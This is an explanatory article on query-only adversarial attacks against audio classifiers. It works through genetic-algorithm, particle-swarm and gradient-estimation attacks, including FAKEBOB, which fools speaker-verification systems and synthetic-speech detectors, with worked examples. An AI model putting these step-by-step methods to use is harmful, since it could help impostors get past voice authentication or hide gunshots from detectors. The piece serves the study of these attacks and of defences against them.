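# Query-only adversarial attacks on audio classifiers, and how augmentation and adversarial training change their cost

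## Audio classifiers and what an attacker learns by querying them

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a recording one label from a fixed list. The label can identify a spoken word, a kind of noise or a speaker, or mark a voice as real or synthetic. Phones run small classifiers all day to detect a phrase such as "Hey Siri", surveillance systems use classifiers to detect gunfire, and some banks use them to check who is calling.

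Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which can mislabel a recording after a change too slight for a listener to notice. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which change works best. If the model runs on a company's server and the attacker has no copy, they can still find a change that works by submitting sounds, reading the answers and adjusting. This is a query-only attack, and the effort it takes depends mainly on how many sounds the attacker has to submit.

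Developers can try to train a classifier so that attackers need more queries to fool it. In data augmentation, they train it on shifted, stretched, masked, noisy or mixed copies of the training data, chosen without regard to the model's errors. In adversarial training, they run an attack against the model as it learns and train it on the sounds the attack produces.

### From a waveform to a label

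A one-second recording of a person saying "yes", sampled at 16 kHz, is a list of 16,000 numbers called the waveform. Each number measures the sound wave at one moment. In a common file format, each is a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. Software usually rescales these integers to between −1 and 1, as Warden (2018) did in *Speech Commands* when screening a large collection of such clips for volume.

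Some networks take the waveform directly, but more often the software first converts it into a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical recipe for audio at 32 kHz. The software cuts the recording into windows of 1,024 samples, starting a new one every 512 samples so that neighbours overlap, and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. It then pools the frequencies into 64 mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones to roughly match human hearing. Finally, it takes the logarithm and divides by the largest absolute value in the table.

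At 16 kHz, windows of 512 samples cover the same stretch of time. The spoken "yes" then becomes 61 windows of 64 values each, or 3,904 numbers instead of 16,000. Many speech systems condense each window further, into a few dozen mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

The network computes one score for each class from this table. A final function, the softmax, usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the highest number becomes the label.

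### What counts as an adversarial example

Here $x$ is the waveform, $y$ is its true label, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered sound any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular label $t$. Targeted attacks are harder. Subramanian and colleagues had much less success with them than with untargeted ones in white-box attacks on five sound-event classifiers.

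The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the making of an adversarial example as an optimisation problem, and there are two common ways to set it up. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, looked for the quietest $\delta$ that makes a speech transcriber output a chosen phrase. The other way is to fix how large the change may be and push down the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

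$$\text{minimise } f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every sample } i,$$

with $x+\delta$ kept between −1 and 1. A margin below zero means that some other class has overtaken the true one, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) takes this as the criterion of success. For a targeted attack, the score of $t$ has to rise above all the others.

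The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, set it at 0.002 for most of their attacks, which is about 65 of the 32,768 integer steps between silence and full scale. Whether a listener notices depends on the recording underneath, so researchers also report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

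$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta},$$

where $P$ is the average of the squared samples. Suppose that the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1 and that the attacker moves every sample up or down by the full 0.002. The powers are 0.01 and 0.000004, their ratio is 2,500, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 34 dB. Lay the same perturbation over a clip ten times quieter and the ratio drops to 14 dB, which would probably be audible as hiss.

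With $\varepsilon$ held at 0.002, Chen and colleagues measured signal-to-noise ratios of 28.5 dB for a white-box attack that takes a single large step and 31.4 dB for FAKEBOB, a query-only attack. Carlini and Wagner also report decibels, but they compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording and give the result as a negative number. If the speech in the example above peaks at 0.5, its perturbation is −48 dB by their measure, which is not equivalent to a signal-to-noise ratio of 48 dB.

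### What each kind of access reveals

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, and can compute the exact gradient, which gives how fast the margin would change with each of the 16,000 samples. A query-only attacker sees only the model's answers. The attack is score-based if those answers include the model's confidence in each class, and label-only (many papers write "decision-based" or "hard-label") if they contain only the winning class.

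Here is what each attacker would learn about the spoken "yes" before and after one small change to the waveform. The scores are invented.

| Access | Original clip | Altered clip |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes 0.62, left 0.21, no 0.09, all other words 0.08; exact gradient | yes 0.55, left 0.30, no 0.08, all other words 0.07; exact gradient |
| Score-based | yes 0.62, left 0.21, no 0.09, all other words 0.08 | yes 0.55, left 0.30, no 0.08, all other words 0.07 |
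| Label-only | yes | yes |

The change reduced the margin from 0.41 to 0.25. A score-based attacker can calculate this drop, keep the change and try a similar one. A white-box attacker would have known which direction to move in before trying anything. A label-only attacker gets the same label before and after the change, and learns only that the change was not enough to alter it.

That difference affects how many queries an attack needs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries per adversarial example and label-only attacks need thousands, though the attacks it compares come largely from work on images. In audio, *MixedTruth* (2026) allowed a label-only attacker between 100 and 5,000 queries per recording against a detector of synthetic speech and synthetic background sound.

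Real services often fall between the two, returning scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for this case. They built a better one and tested it in targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries, giving it only the top score. A label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly beat it. So extra information reduces the number of queries needed only when the search method uses it well.

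A query here means one sound submitted and one answer received. A step is one update of the attacker's candidate sound, or set of candidates, and may take one query or many. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, FAKEBOB ran for up to 200 steps and used 50 trial sounds to choose each step's direction, so 200 steps took roughly 10,000 queries. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker may make for one sound. Suya and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion all limit this budget.

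A transfer attack needs few queries or none. The attacker obtains a substitute model, uses white-box access to it to make adversarial examples, and submits them to the target in the hope that they work there too. Some attackers first query the target to collect labels for training the substitute. Hybrid attacks use a substitute to give a query-only search a better starting point.

Adversarial examples transferred poorly in the one sound-event comparison by Subramanian and colleagues. They made untargeted white-box examples for each of five classifiers and tried them on the other four. The best pairing fooled the second model just under 10% of the time, and no pairing exceeded 0.2% against the one classifier that took raw waveforms. However, these perturbations were very quiet, often 50 dB below the signal, and most were not designed to go further than fooling the first model required, so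 louder ones might well have transferred more often.

### What is particular to audio

A one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, so an attacker who estimated the gradient by changing one sample at a time would need about 16,000 queries for a single estimate. The test recordings in the larger speaker set of Chen and colleagues last 11.7 seconds on average, or about 187,000 samples. Practical attacks therefore change many samples at once.

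White-box attackers can usually take gradients through the conversion from waveform to spectrogram or MFCCs, since the standard operations have derivatives almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner did this through a complete transcription system, MFCC stage included, and succeeded on every pair of recording and target phrase they tried. In the same month, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) argued in *Did you hear that?* that these layers have no usable derivative, so gradient methods could not reach the waveform, and gave this as a reason to attack a keyword classifier by queries alone. Their claim was wrong in general, and the obstacle was probably software. Rounding and lossy compression such as MP3 do block gradients, and white-box attackers have to approximate them. A query-only attacker needs no derivatives for any of these steps.

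A spectrogram stage does not seem to offer much protection by itself either. Subramanian and colleagues used the same white-box method to attack two versions of a network, one taking log-mel spectrograms as input and the other raw waveforms. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 55.7 dB for the spectrogram version and 45.6 dB for the waveform version, so the attack on the spectrogram version succeeded with a perturbation about 10 dB quieter. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of models.

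Saving an adversarial example to a file can also undo the attack. The search usually works with fractional numbers, but a 16-bit file rounds each sample to a multiple of about 0.00003 on the scale from −1 to 1, and some adversarial examples stop working once rounded. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examined this for image classifiers and found that it affected 29 attack methods and 14 of 20 published tools.

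A rounding error of half a quantization step is small next to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002, but it can undo a query-only attack because attackers tend to stop at the first success, when the margin is barely below zero. Chen and colleagues measured an average margin of −0.10 for two query-only attacks on a speaker model whose scores range over tens of units. A white-box attack that kept searching after its first success reached −46 within ten steps. Carlini and Wagner also found that faint random noise, too weak to disturb an ordinary recording, removed the effect of their smallest perturbations.

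Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by saving every adversarial recording as a 16-bit file before testing it. An attacker can do the same before each query, so that every answer is for a sound that can be stored as a file. Unevenly spaced amplitude levels complicate this a little. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that telephone codecs often space their levels closely where speech needs the detail and widely elsewhere, so the rounding error depends on the amplitude.

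When reading the literature, it matters most whether a study perturbs the waveform or perturbs the spectrogram or MFCCs. An attacker can't submit a spectrogram to a service that accepts audio files, and an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound, because neighbouring windows share samples and neighbouring bands share frequencies. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) makes this point about an early attack on speech recognition, which produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial audio. Sound can be rebuilt from altered features, though *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) reports that speech rebuilt from perturbed MFCCs stayed intelligible but sounded very different from the original, because MFCCs discard information.

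Limits on changes to the waveform also can't be converted directly into limits on changes to the features. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) attacked keyword clips in eight iterations with a step size of 0.002, the same number as the speaker recognition limit above, but applied it to MFCC values. A small change in the waveform can produce a large change in the features, and an attacker who controls only the waveform can't produce many of the changes that a limit on the features allows. A model that resists attacks under one kind of limit may therefore fail under the other.

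### The recurring datasets

Four collections supply most of the sounds in this field:

- SpeechCommands: Warden's collection of single spoken words, with 105,829 clips of up to one second, 35 words and 2,618 speakers in its second version. Studies from early 2018 use a smaller first version of about 65,000 clips.
- ESC-50: 2,000 five-second recordings of environmental sounds in 50 classes, from dog barks to chainsaws.
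- UrbanSound8K: city noises in ten classes, in clips that *Listening to the World Improves Speech Command Recognition* (2017) describes as four seconds long.
- LibriSpeech: 1,000 hours of people reading English aloud, which speaker-recognition studies relabel by reader. Chen and colleagues use one set of 10 speakers and another of 251.

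## Attacks that evolve a population of candidate sounds

A score-based attacker can work with many altered copies of a recording at once. In each round, the attacker submits every copy to the model, ranks the copies by the scores that come back, and uses the better ones to make the next set. The set is called a population, each copy is a candidate, each round is a generation, and the number used to rank a candidate is its fitness. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), attackers usually define fitness by how well a candidate fools the model and how well it keeps within the limits on the perturbation. Each generation takes about as many queries as there are candidates.

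### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in 2018 to attack a small convolutional network that recognised SpeechCommands words with 90% accuracy and returned a probability for each word. Given a clip and a target word, their attack runs as follows:

1. Copy the clip many times and add random noise to a random subset of the samples in each copy. The noise affects only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which can move a sample by at most 255 integer levels, or about 0.008 on the scale from −1 to 1.
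2. Submit every copy and base its fitness on the score of the target word.
3. Stop if the fittest copy now gets the target label.
4. Otherwise draw pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter copies.
5. Mix the samples of each pair into a child (crossover).
6. Add a little more noise to the children, with a very small probability (mutation).
7. Replace the whole population with the children and return to the second step. Give up after 500 generations.

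The odds in the fourth step come from the softmax function. A candidate with fitness $s_i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours the best candidates. At a low temperature nearly every child descends from the top one or two. At a high temperature the draw is close to a lottery.

### One generation by hand

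The example is again the spoken "yes", with "no" as the target. The classifier gives "no" a score of 0.09 on the original clip. The population has four candidates, the noise changes only six samples, and $T$ is 0.05. All the numbers are invented, and the changes to samples are in 16-bit integer levels.

| Candidate | Changes to the six samples | Score for "no" | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
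| A | +40, 0, −90, 0, 0, +15 | 0.11 | 17% |
| B | 0, −120, 0, +60, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 47% |
| C | −30, 0, 0, 0, +75, 0 | 0.08 | 10% |
| D | 0, 0, +110, 0, −50, 0 | 0.13 | 26% |

The attacker draws four pairs of parents. The first child gets samples 1, 2 and 4 from B and the rest from D, and then a mutation adds 20 to its last sample. The other children each get their first three samples from one parent and their last three from the other.

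| Child | Parents | Changes to the six samples | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, D | 0, −120, +110, +60, −50, +20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | B, A | 0, −120, 0, 0, 0, +15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | D, B | 0, 0, +110, +60, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | B, C | 0, −120, 0, 0, +75, 0 | 0.12 |

Scoring the children took four queries. The average score rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and the best from 0.16 to 0.24, mostly because the first child combined useful changes from B and D. "Yes" still has the highest score, so the attack continues. The children replace all their parents, including B, so with worse luck the best score could have fallen. Many later versions copy the best few candidates, the elite, into the next generation unchanged.

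None of this required a gradient, because the attacker only compared scores for complete sounds. But the attacker adds noise without knowing which changes will help, and can't tell from a score of 0.16 which of B's two changes did. The only way to find out is to mix, mutate and submit again.

### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues used 500 clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to make the classifier label each clip as each of the nine other words. Of these 4,500 attacks, 87% succeeded within 500 generations. The median attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. The population size is given only in the published code, so the number of queries can't be calculated from the 500-generation limit alone.

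In the listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful adversarial clips without knowing the original or target words. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the target 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. The paper gives no figure for the same listeners on unaltered clips, so some of those errors may come from recordings that were already hard to make out.

### Particle swarms

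Du, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *SirenAttack*, replaced breeding with particle swarm optimisation, a method that Eberhart and Kennedy introduced in 1995. Candidates, here called particles, don't die or have children. Each one is a perturbation that moves through the space of possible perturbations, drawn partly towards the best place it has been and partly towards the best place any particle has found. Du and colleagues list their settings without printing the update equations, which in the standard form are

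$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - p_i) + c_2 r_2 (b^{*} - p_i), \qquad p_i \leftarrow p_i + v_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of particle $i$, a list of 16,000 changes to a one-second clip, and $v_i$ is its velocity, the amount to add to each of those changes. $b_i$ is the best position the particle has found so far, and $b^{*}$ is the best position the whole swarm has found. The inertia weight $w$ sets how much of the old velocity carries over, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the pulls toward these two best positions, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

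Du and colleagues used 25 particles and set both $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 1.4961. They lowered $w$ from 0.9 to 0.1 during the search so that particles searched widely at first and settled later. Suppose that, for a single sample, a particle's current change is +100, its velocity is +20, its own best is +140 and the swarm's best is +300. With $w = 0.9$, $r_1 = 0.5$ and $r_2 = 0.2$, the new velocity is about 18 + 30 + 60 = 108, and the change becomes about +208.

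The swarm tries to minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} f_j(x+p_i) - f_t(x+p_i),\ \kappa\Big),$$

which is the lead of the strongest other class over the target $t$. Du and colleagues set the floor $\kappa$ to zero, so a particle has nothing more to gain once the target has caught up.

Each swarm runs for up to 30 iterations. If no particle has produced the target label by then, the attack keeps only the best particle and uses it as one of the starting points for a new swarm. Restarting presumably helps when the particles have clustered around a poor solution, because the new swarm can search widely again without losing the best result so far. The attack allows up to 300 such rounds, or at most 225,000 queries per clip.

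Du and colleagues ran this query-only version on several kinds of classifier, always with a target label. Each range below covers the networks they attacked for that dataset.

| Task | Dataset | Attack success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | SpeechCommands | 84–95% | 14–22 dB | 101–463 s |
| Longer commands | Synthetic speech, 11 phrases | 89–94% | 15–18 dB | 381–603 s |
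| Speaker recognition | IEMOCAP, 10 speakers | 92–99% | 15–23 dB | 376–572 s |
| Sound events | ESC-50 | 81–85% | about 18 dB | 269–329 s |
| Sound events | UrbanSound8K | 80–84% | 13–20 dB | 487–610 s |
| Sound events | AudioSet | 91–93% | 14–22 dB | 284–403 s |
| Music genre | GTZAN, 10 genres | 89–91% | 15–17 dB | 452–521 s |

The sound-event rows rest on much less evidence than the others. They come from 150 attacks per dataset, while the SpeechCommands row comes from 18,000 attacks per network. Each sound-event attack was meant to make the classifier label a threatening sound, such as a gunshot, as a harmless one, such as a dog bark. Two of the ESC-50 classifiers also scored above 99.8% on unaltered clips, which looks too high for 50 classes with 40 clips each and may mean that training and test data overlapped.

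The highest success rate on SpeechCommands, 95%, came from a swarm attack on the same network design that Alzantot and colleagues had attacked with 87% success using a genetic algorithm. The difference doesn't show that swarms beat genetic algorithms, because Du and colleagues capped the swarm attack's noise at 800, apparently in 16-bit levels, about three times what the genetic attack allowed. With a noise cap of 100 and at most 100 rounds, their attack succeeded 82% of the time, and raising the cap to 1,000 brought this to 90%. The difficulty also depended on the pair of words. Turning "yes" into "stop" could take 10 iterations, while the reverse took 160.

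Their listening test included unaltered clips as a control, which the earlier test lacked. Two hundred native English speakers each heard 20 unaltered and 20 adversarial clips and picked a word for each from a list of ten. They recognised 93.5% of the unaltered clips and 92% of the adversarial ones. Nobody heard a target word, though about half noticed noise. The clips came from the attack on the network just mentioned, where the noise was quieter (22 dB on average) than in the attacks on the other SpeechCommands networks, so the result doesn't apply to the attacks at 14 dB.

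SirenAttack also has a white-box version, which uses a swarm to find roughly suitable noise and then refines it with exact gradients. Du and colleagues expected the query-only version to be slower and noisier, but they did not test the two on the same model. They tested the white-box version only on DeepSpeech, a speech transcriber. It succeeded every time at 17 to 19 dB and took 26 to 32 minutes per recording. The query-only attacks on classifiers finished sooner, probably because forcing one label out of ten is much easier than forcing a whole sentence.

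### Why the search slows down near the goal

Early in an attack, many random changes raise the target's score slightly, and a population finds some of them quickly. Towards the end, the best candidate may need changes to only a few particular audio samples. If only 20 of 16,000 samples still matter, a random change to one sample hits a useful one about once in 800 tries, so most mutations don't improve the candidate. Mutations that help only in combination tend to disappear before they can accumulate.

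Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues addressed both problems in 2018, in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*. They wanted DeepSpeech to transcribe a recording as a chosen two-word phrase, and their fitness measured how likely the network's output made that phrase. To keep the search from stalling, they let the mutation probability $p$ depend on recent progress:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|\text{current best score} - \text{previous best score}|},$$

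where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. When the best score barely moves, the fraction grows and the children receive more noise, so that several changes can build up together. The attack also filters the noise to keep only frequencies above about 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the attack stops breeding candidates and estimates a gradient instead. It changes one audio sample slightly, submits the result and measures the effect on the score. Testing every sample would take too many queries, so the attack tests 100 random samples each time and uses the estimated gradient to adjust the best candidate.

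After at most 3,000 generations, 35 of 100 recordings produced exactly the chosen phrase. Taori and colleagues don't report results for either phase alone, so the second phase's contribution is hard to tell. The final transcripts averaged 2.3 edits from the target. Since the successes count as zero, the failures must have averaged about 3.5, so many of them probably ran out of generations before reaching the second phase.

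### One noise pattern for many recordings

All of these attacks start a new search for each recording. In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), Reif, Bonasera and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead evolved a single pattern of noise that disrupts recordings the attacker has never heard. They focused on ships' radio traffic, where an attacker would have no time to search for a new perturbation for each message. The targets were again transcribers, Wav2Vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper, and the aim was only to cause errors.

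The only model output that Reif and colleagues' attack uses is the transcript. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) describes an earlier genetic attack with the same limit. It ranked candidates on two measures, how much the transcript changed and how similar the audio remained. Reif and colleagues combine the two into one fitness score. They add up the character errors that a pattern causes across a set of training recordings and subtract a penalty if the pattern's energy exceeds a chosen fraction of the speech's energy.

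Each candidate is a four-second block of noise that repeats to fill the length of a recording. At 16 kHz the block has 64,000 samples, but each value is held for ten samples, so the search covers only 6,400 values. Most values start at zero, so the noise comes in short bursts, somewhat like the consonants p, t and k, which transcribers often get wrong. In the main experiments, 100 candidates evolved for 30 generations on 10 training recordings, and the best fifth passed unchanged into each new generation. This took about 30,000 queries, and the attacker can add the resulting pattern to any number of recordings.

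With the penalty starting at half the energy of the speech, the pattern raised Wav2Vec's word error rate on LibriSpeech from 7% to 51%. Random noise of the kind the search starts from had almost no effect, so the evolution caused the damage. In the most effective of ten repeats, Wav2Vec got more than a fifth of the words wrong in 86% of recordings. The noise was loud, perhaps only 3 dB below the speech, compared with 13 to 23 dB below for SirenAttack. Nineteen listeners transcribed eight of the altered recordings with far fewer errors than Wav2Vec, and most said they understood the recordings with little effort, but they could hear the noise.

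Whisper was much harder to attack than Wav2Vec because most candidates had little effect on its transcripts. Their fitness values were therefore nearly the same, which gave the search little basis for selecting among them. Whisper's output for the same sound also varied between queries. Fitness rose slowly over many generations, whereas against Wav2Vec it rose sharply in the first few. But patterns evolved on Wav2Vec did more damage to Whisper's transcripts on average than patterns evolved on Whisper itself. An attacker who gets too little information from one model can therefore evolve the noise on a more responsive model and transfer it.

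### Searching fewer numbers

Particle swarm and evolutionary searches work better when they have fewer numbers to choose. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a 2026 attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, each particle describes only the outline and layout of a physical patch. Recent attacks on audio classifiers have also moved away from adjusting every sample.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIA*, attacked a music-genre classifier by rewriting short passages. The attack first silences one passage at a time to find which most affects the classifier's output. A generative model designed to fill gaps in damaged recordings then produces a replacement for that passage, and the attacker searches over the short list of numbers that controls what the model produces. The search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws candidates from a normal distribution, moves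 its mean towards the candidates that scored best, and widens it along directions that have improved the score. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) also searches a short list of numbers for speaker impersonation, where searching the audio directly would involve 48,000 samples.

Liu and colleagues report that their attack, MAIA, had an untargeted success rate of 77.9% on GTZAN with a limit of 1,000 queries, against 65.7% and 72.4% for two attacks that estimate gradients. Listeners also found MAIA's changes harder to notice. But the other two attacks added noise to the music, while MAIA rewrote passages with a generative model, so its advantage may come more from that model than from evolution. The reported accuracy under attack, 60.1%, also contradicts the 77.9% success rate, because misclassifying that share of the same tracks would leave accuracy at 22.1%.

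A search can also keep its best candidates without breeding them. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) tested the synthetic-speech detector of their employer, Resemble AI, with chains of everyday effects such as echo, background noise and MP3 compression. Their program tries about 110 variants of these effects, keeps the ones that shift the detector's score most, and extends each with a further effect. Before querying the detector, it discards any chain that makes the words or the speaker hard to recognise. This left 4,847 chains to submit across eight recordings, about 600 per recording. Some chains of only two effects made the detector label genuine speech as synthetic, and the 100 largest score shifts all came from genuine recordings.

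## Attacks that estimate the gradient from confidence scores

An attacker who evolves a population of sounds uses the model's scores only to rank the candidates. An attacker can also use the size of each change in score to help choose how to alter the sound. If adding a little noise lowers the margin by 0.01, subtracting the same noise would probably raise it by about 0.01. With enough of these measurements, an attacker can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker computes exactly, and use it to adjust every sample of the sound at once.

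### Changing one sample at a time

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker raises one audio sample by a small amount $h$, submits the result and divides the change in the loss by $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}.$$

$L$ is the loss, which the attacker wants to reduce (in an untargeted attack, usually the margin), and $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that raising sample 4,000 of the spoken "yes" by 0.001 lowers the margin from 0.4100 to 0.4098. The derivative for that sample is about −0.2. Estimating the derivatives for all 16,000 samples takes 16,001 queries, one for the unaltered clip and one for each sample. The changes in the margin are also so small that a service could hide most of them by rounding its scores to two decimal places.

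Changing several samples in each query doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. Each query measures how fast the loss changes in one direction, which gives one linear equation in 16,000 unknowns. With fewer than 16,000 equations, infinitely many gradients fit the results. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that each estimate for a three-second recording takes 48,000 queries or more. An attack of 100 steps would then need at least 4.8 million queries, so practical attacks use a rough estimate of the gradient.

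### Averaging random noise

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2018, change every sample in every query. The attacker draws $m$ noise vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$, whose entries are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. They add each vector to the sound at a small scale $\sigma$, query the results, and average the vectors, weighting each by the loss it produced:

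$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x + \sigma u_j)\, u_j.$$

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so $L(x + \sigma u) \approx L(x) + \sigma\, (g \cdot u)$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying this by $u$ and averaging over many draws of $u$ brings the first term to zero, because each entry of $u$ is positive as often as negative. The second term becomes $\sigma g$, because the product of two different entries of $u$ averages to zero and the square of any entry averages to one. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves $g$.

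With only a few dozen draws, the first term doesn't vanish. The margin of the spoken "yes" is 0.41, and the noise might move it by 0.004 either way. Every vector then gets a weight close to 0.41, and the average is almost entirely random. The usual remedy is to use each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{m/2} \big[L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)\big]\, u_j.$$

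An attacker can query the sound with a noise vector added and again with it subtracted, then weight the vector by the difference between the two losses, which exactly cancels the constant they share. If adding the noise gives a margin of 0.406 and subtracting it gives 0.414, the vector's weight is −0.008. The attacker can instead query the unaltered sound once and subtract its loss from all the others. This tests twice as many directions for nearly the same number of queries but leaves more error where the loss is curved. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses both versions against image classifiers.

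Most attacks keep only the signs of the estimate. They move every sample by the same small amount $\eta$ and clip the result:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x - \eta\, \text{sign}(\hat g)\big).$$

If a sample has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, clipping moves it back to the nearest value within $\varepsilon$. Clipping also keeps every sample between −1 and 1. For example, a sample might start at 0.1000 and reach 0.1015, with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $\eta = 0.001$. If the estimated gradient is negative, raising the sample should lower the loss, so the next step raises it to 0.1025. Clipping then lowers it to 0.1020.

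### How good the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ measures the accuracy of the estimate. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and about 0 for a random guess. A short calculation gives its typical size, assuming the loss is linear over the distance the noise covers, the model returns exact and repeatable scores, the constant term has cancelled, and the $m$ directions are independent.

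Each direction contributes $(g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$ to the sum. Scale $g$ to length one and call the first factor $a_j$, which is then a standard normal number. Along $g$, the contributions are $a_j^2$. They are never negative and average one, so they add up to about $m$. At right angles to $g$, each contribution is $a_j$ times random noise in the remaining $d-1$ dimensions. These point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a total length of about $\sqrt{m(d-1)}$. The cosine is therefore roughly

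$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + m(d-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}} \quad \text{when } m \text{ is much smaller than } d.$$

For a one-second clip with 16,000 samples, this gives about 0.06 for 50 directions and 0.14 for 300. Paired noise does worse per query, since 50 queries cover only 25 independent directions and give 0.04. Even 16,000 random directions reach only 0.71 because they overlap. Finite differences would recover the whole gradient with almost the same number of queries.

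A cosine of 0.06 means that the attacker moves about 52% of the samples in the right direction, which is enough to make progress because there are so many samples. If the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, a signed step lowers the loss by about 6% as much as a white-box step of the same size. Over many steps, the errors partly cancel while the correct part accumulates. If the true gradient stayed the same for 100 steps of 50 directions each, and clipping did not interfere, the total change would have a cosine of about 0.4 with that gradient. Real gradients shift as the sound changes, so the gain is usually smaller.

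Estimating the gradient from 300 directions instead of 50 takes six times as many queries per step but makes each step only about 2.4 times as effective. Attackers therefore tend to take many steps based on rough estimates, although the errors add noise to the audio that doesn't help fool the classifier.

### FAKEBOB

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, used NES to make speaker-recognition systems mistake one person's voice for another's. Their attack, FAKEBOB, makes 50 queries per step, in 25 pairs, with $\sigma = 0.001$. The loss depends on the system's decision rule. In the table, $S_i$ is the score of enrolled speaker $i$, $t$ is the target and $\theta$ is the minimum score for acceptance.

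| Task | Decision | Loss for a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Always names the highest-scoring speaker | $\max_{i \neq t} S_i - S_t$ |
| Verification | Accepts or rejects a claim to be the one enrolled speaker | $\theta - S_t$ |
| Open-set identification | Names the highest-scoring speaker, or rejects the voice if that score is below $\theta$ | $\max(\theta,\ \max_{i \neq t} S_i) - S_t$ |

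In untargeted attacks, the loss is the ordinary margin for closed-set identification and $\theta - \max_i S_i$ for open-set identification. Every loss has a floor of $-\kappa$, so if $\kappa$ is above zero, the attack continues until the target leads by $\kappa$.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold $\theta$, so FAKEBOB estimates it from a voice that the system rejects. The attacker takes the voice's highest score as the initial guess, raises it by a tenth, and runs NES until the score reaches the new guess. If the system still rejects the voice, the attacker raises the guess by the same amount and runs NES again. Once the system accepts the voice, its current score becomes the estimate, which can't be below the true threshold. For five thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84 on one system, the estimates were 0.02 to 0.03 too high. Each estimate took 10 to 13 minutes, which would be roughly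 1,200 to 1,500 queries at the speed of the main attack.

A verification attack could probably work without estimating the threshold $\theta$, because $\theta$ is a constant there and does not affect the gradient. The attacker could raise the score until the system accepts. In open-set identification, however, $\theta$ determines whether the attacker also has to lower a rival speaker's score.

Chen and colleagues attacked two statistical systems, one based on a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) and one on i-vectors, and a neural network system based on x-vectors. They aimed for about 100 targeted attacks per task, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.002 and allowed up to 1,000 steps, or 50,000 queries. The query counts below are the average number of steps multiplied by 50.

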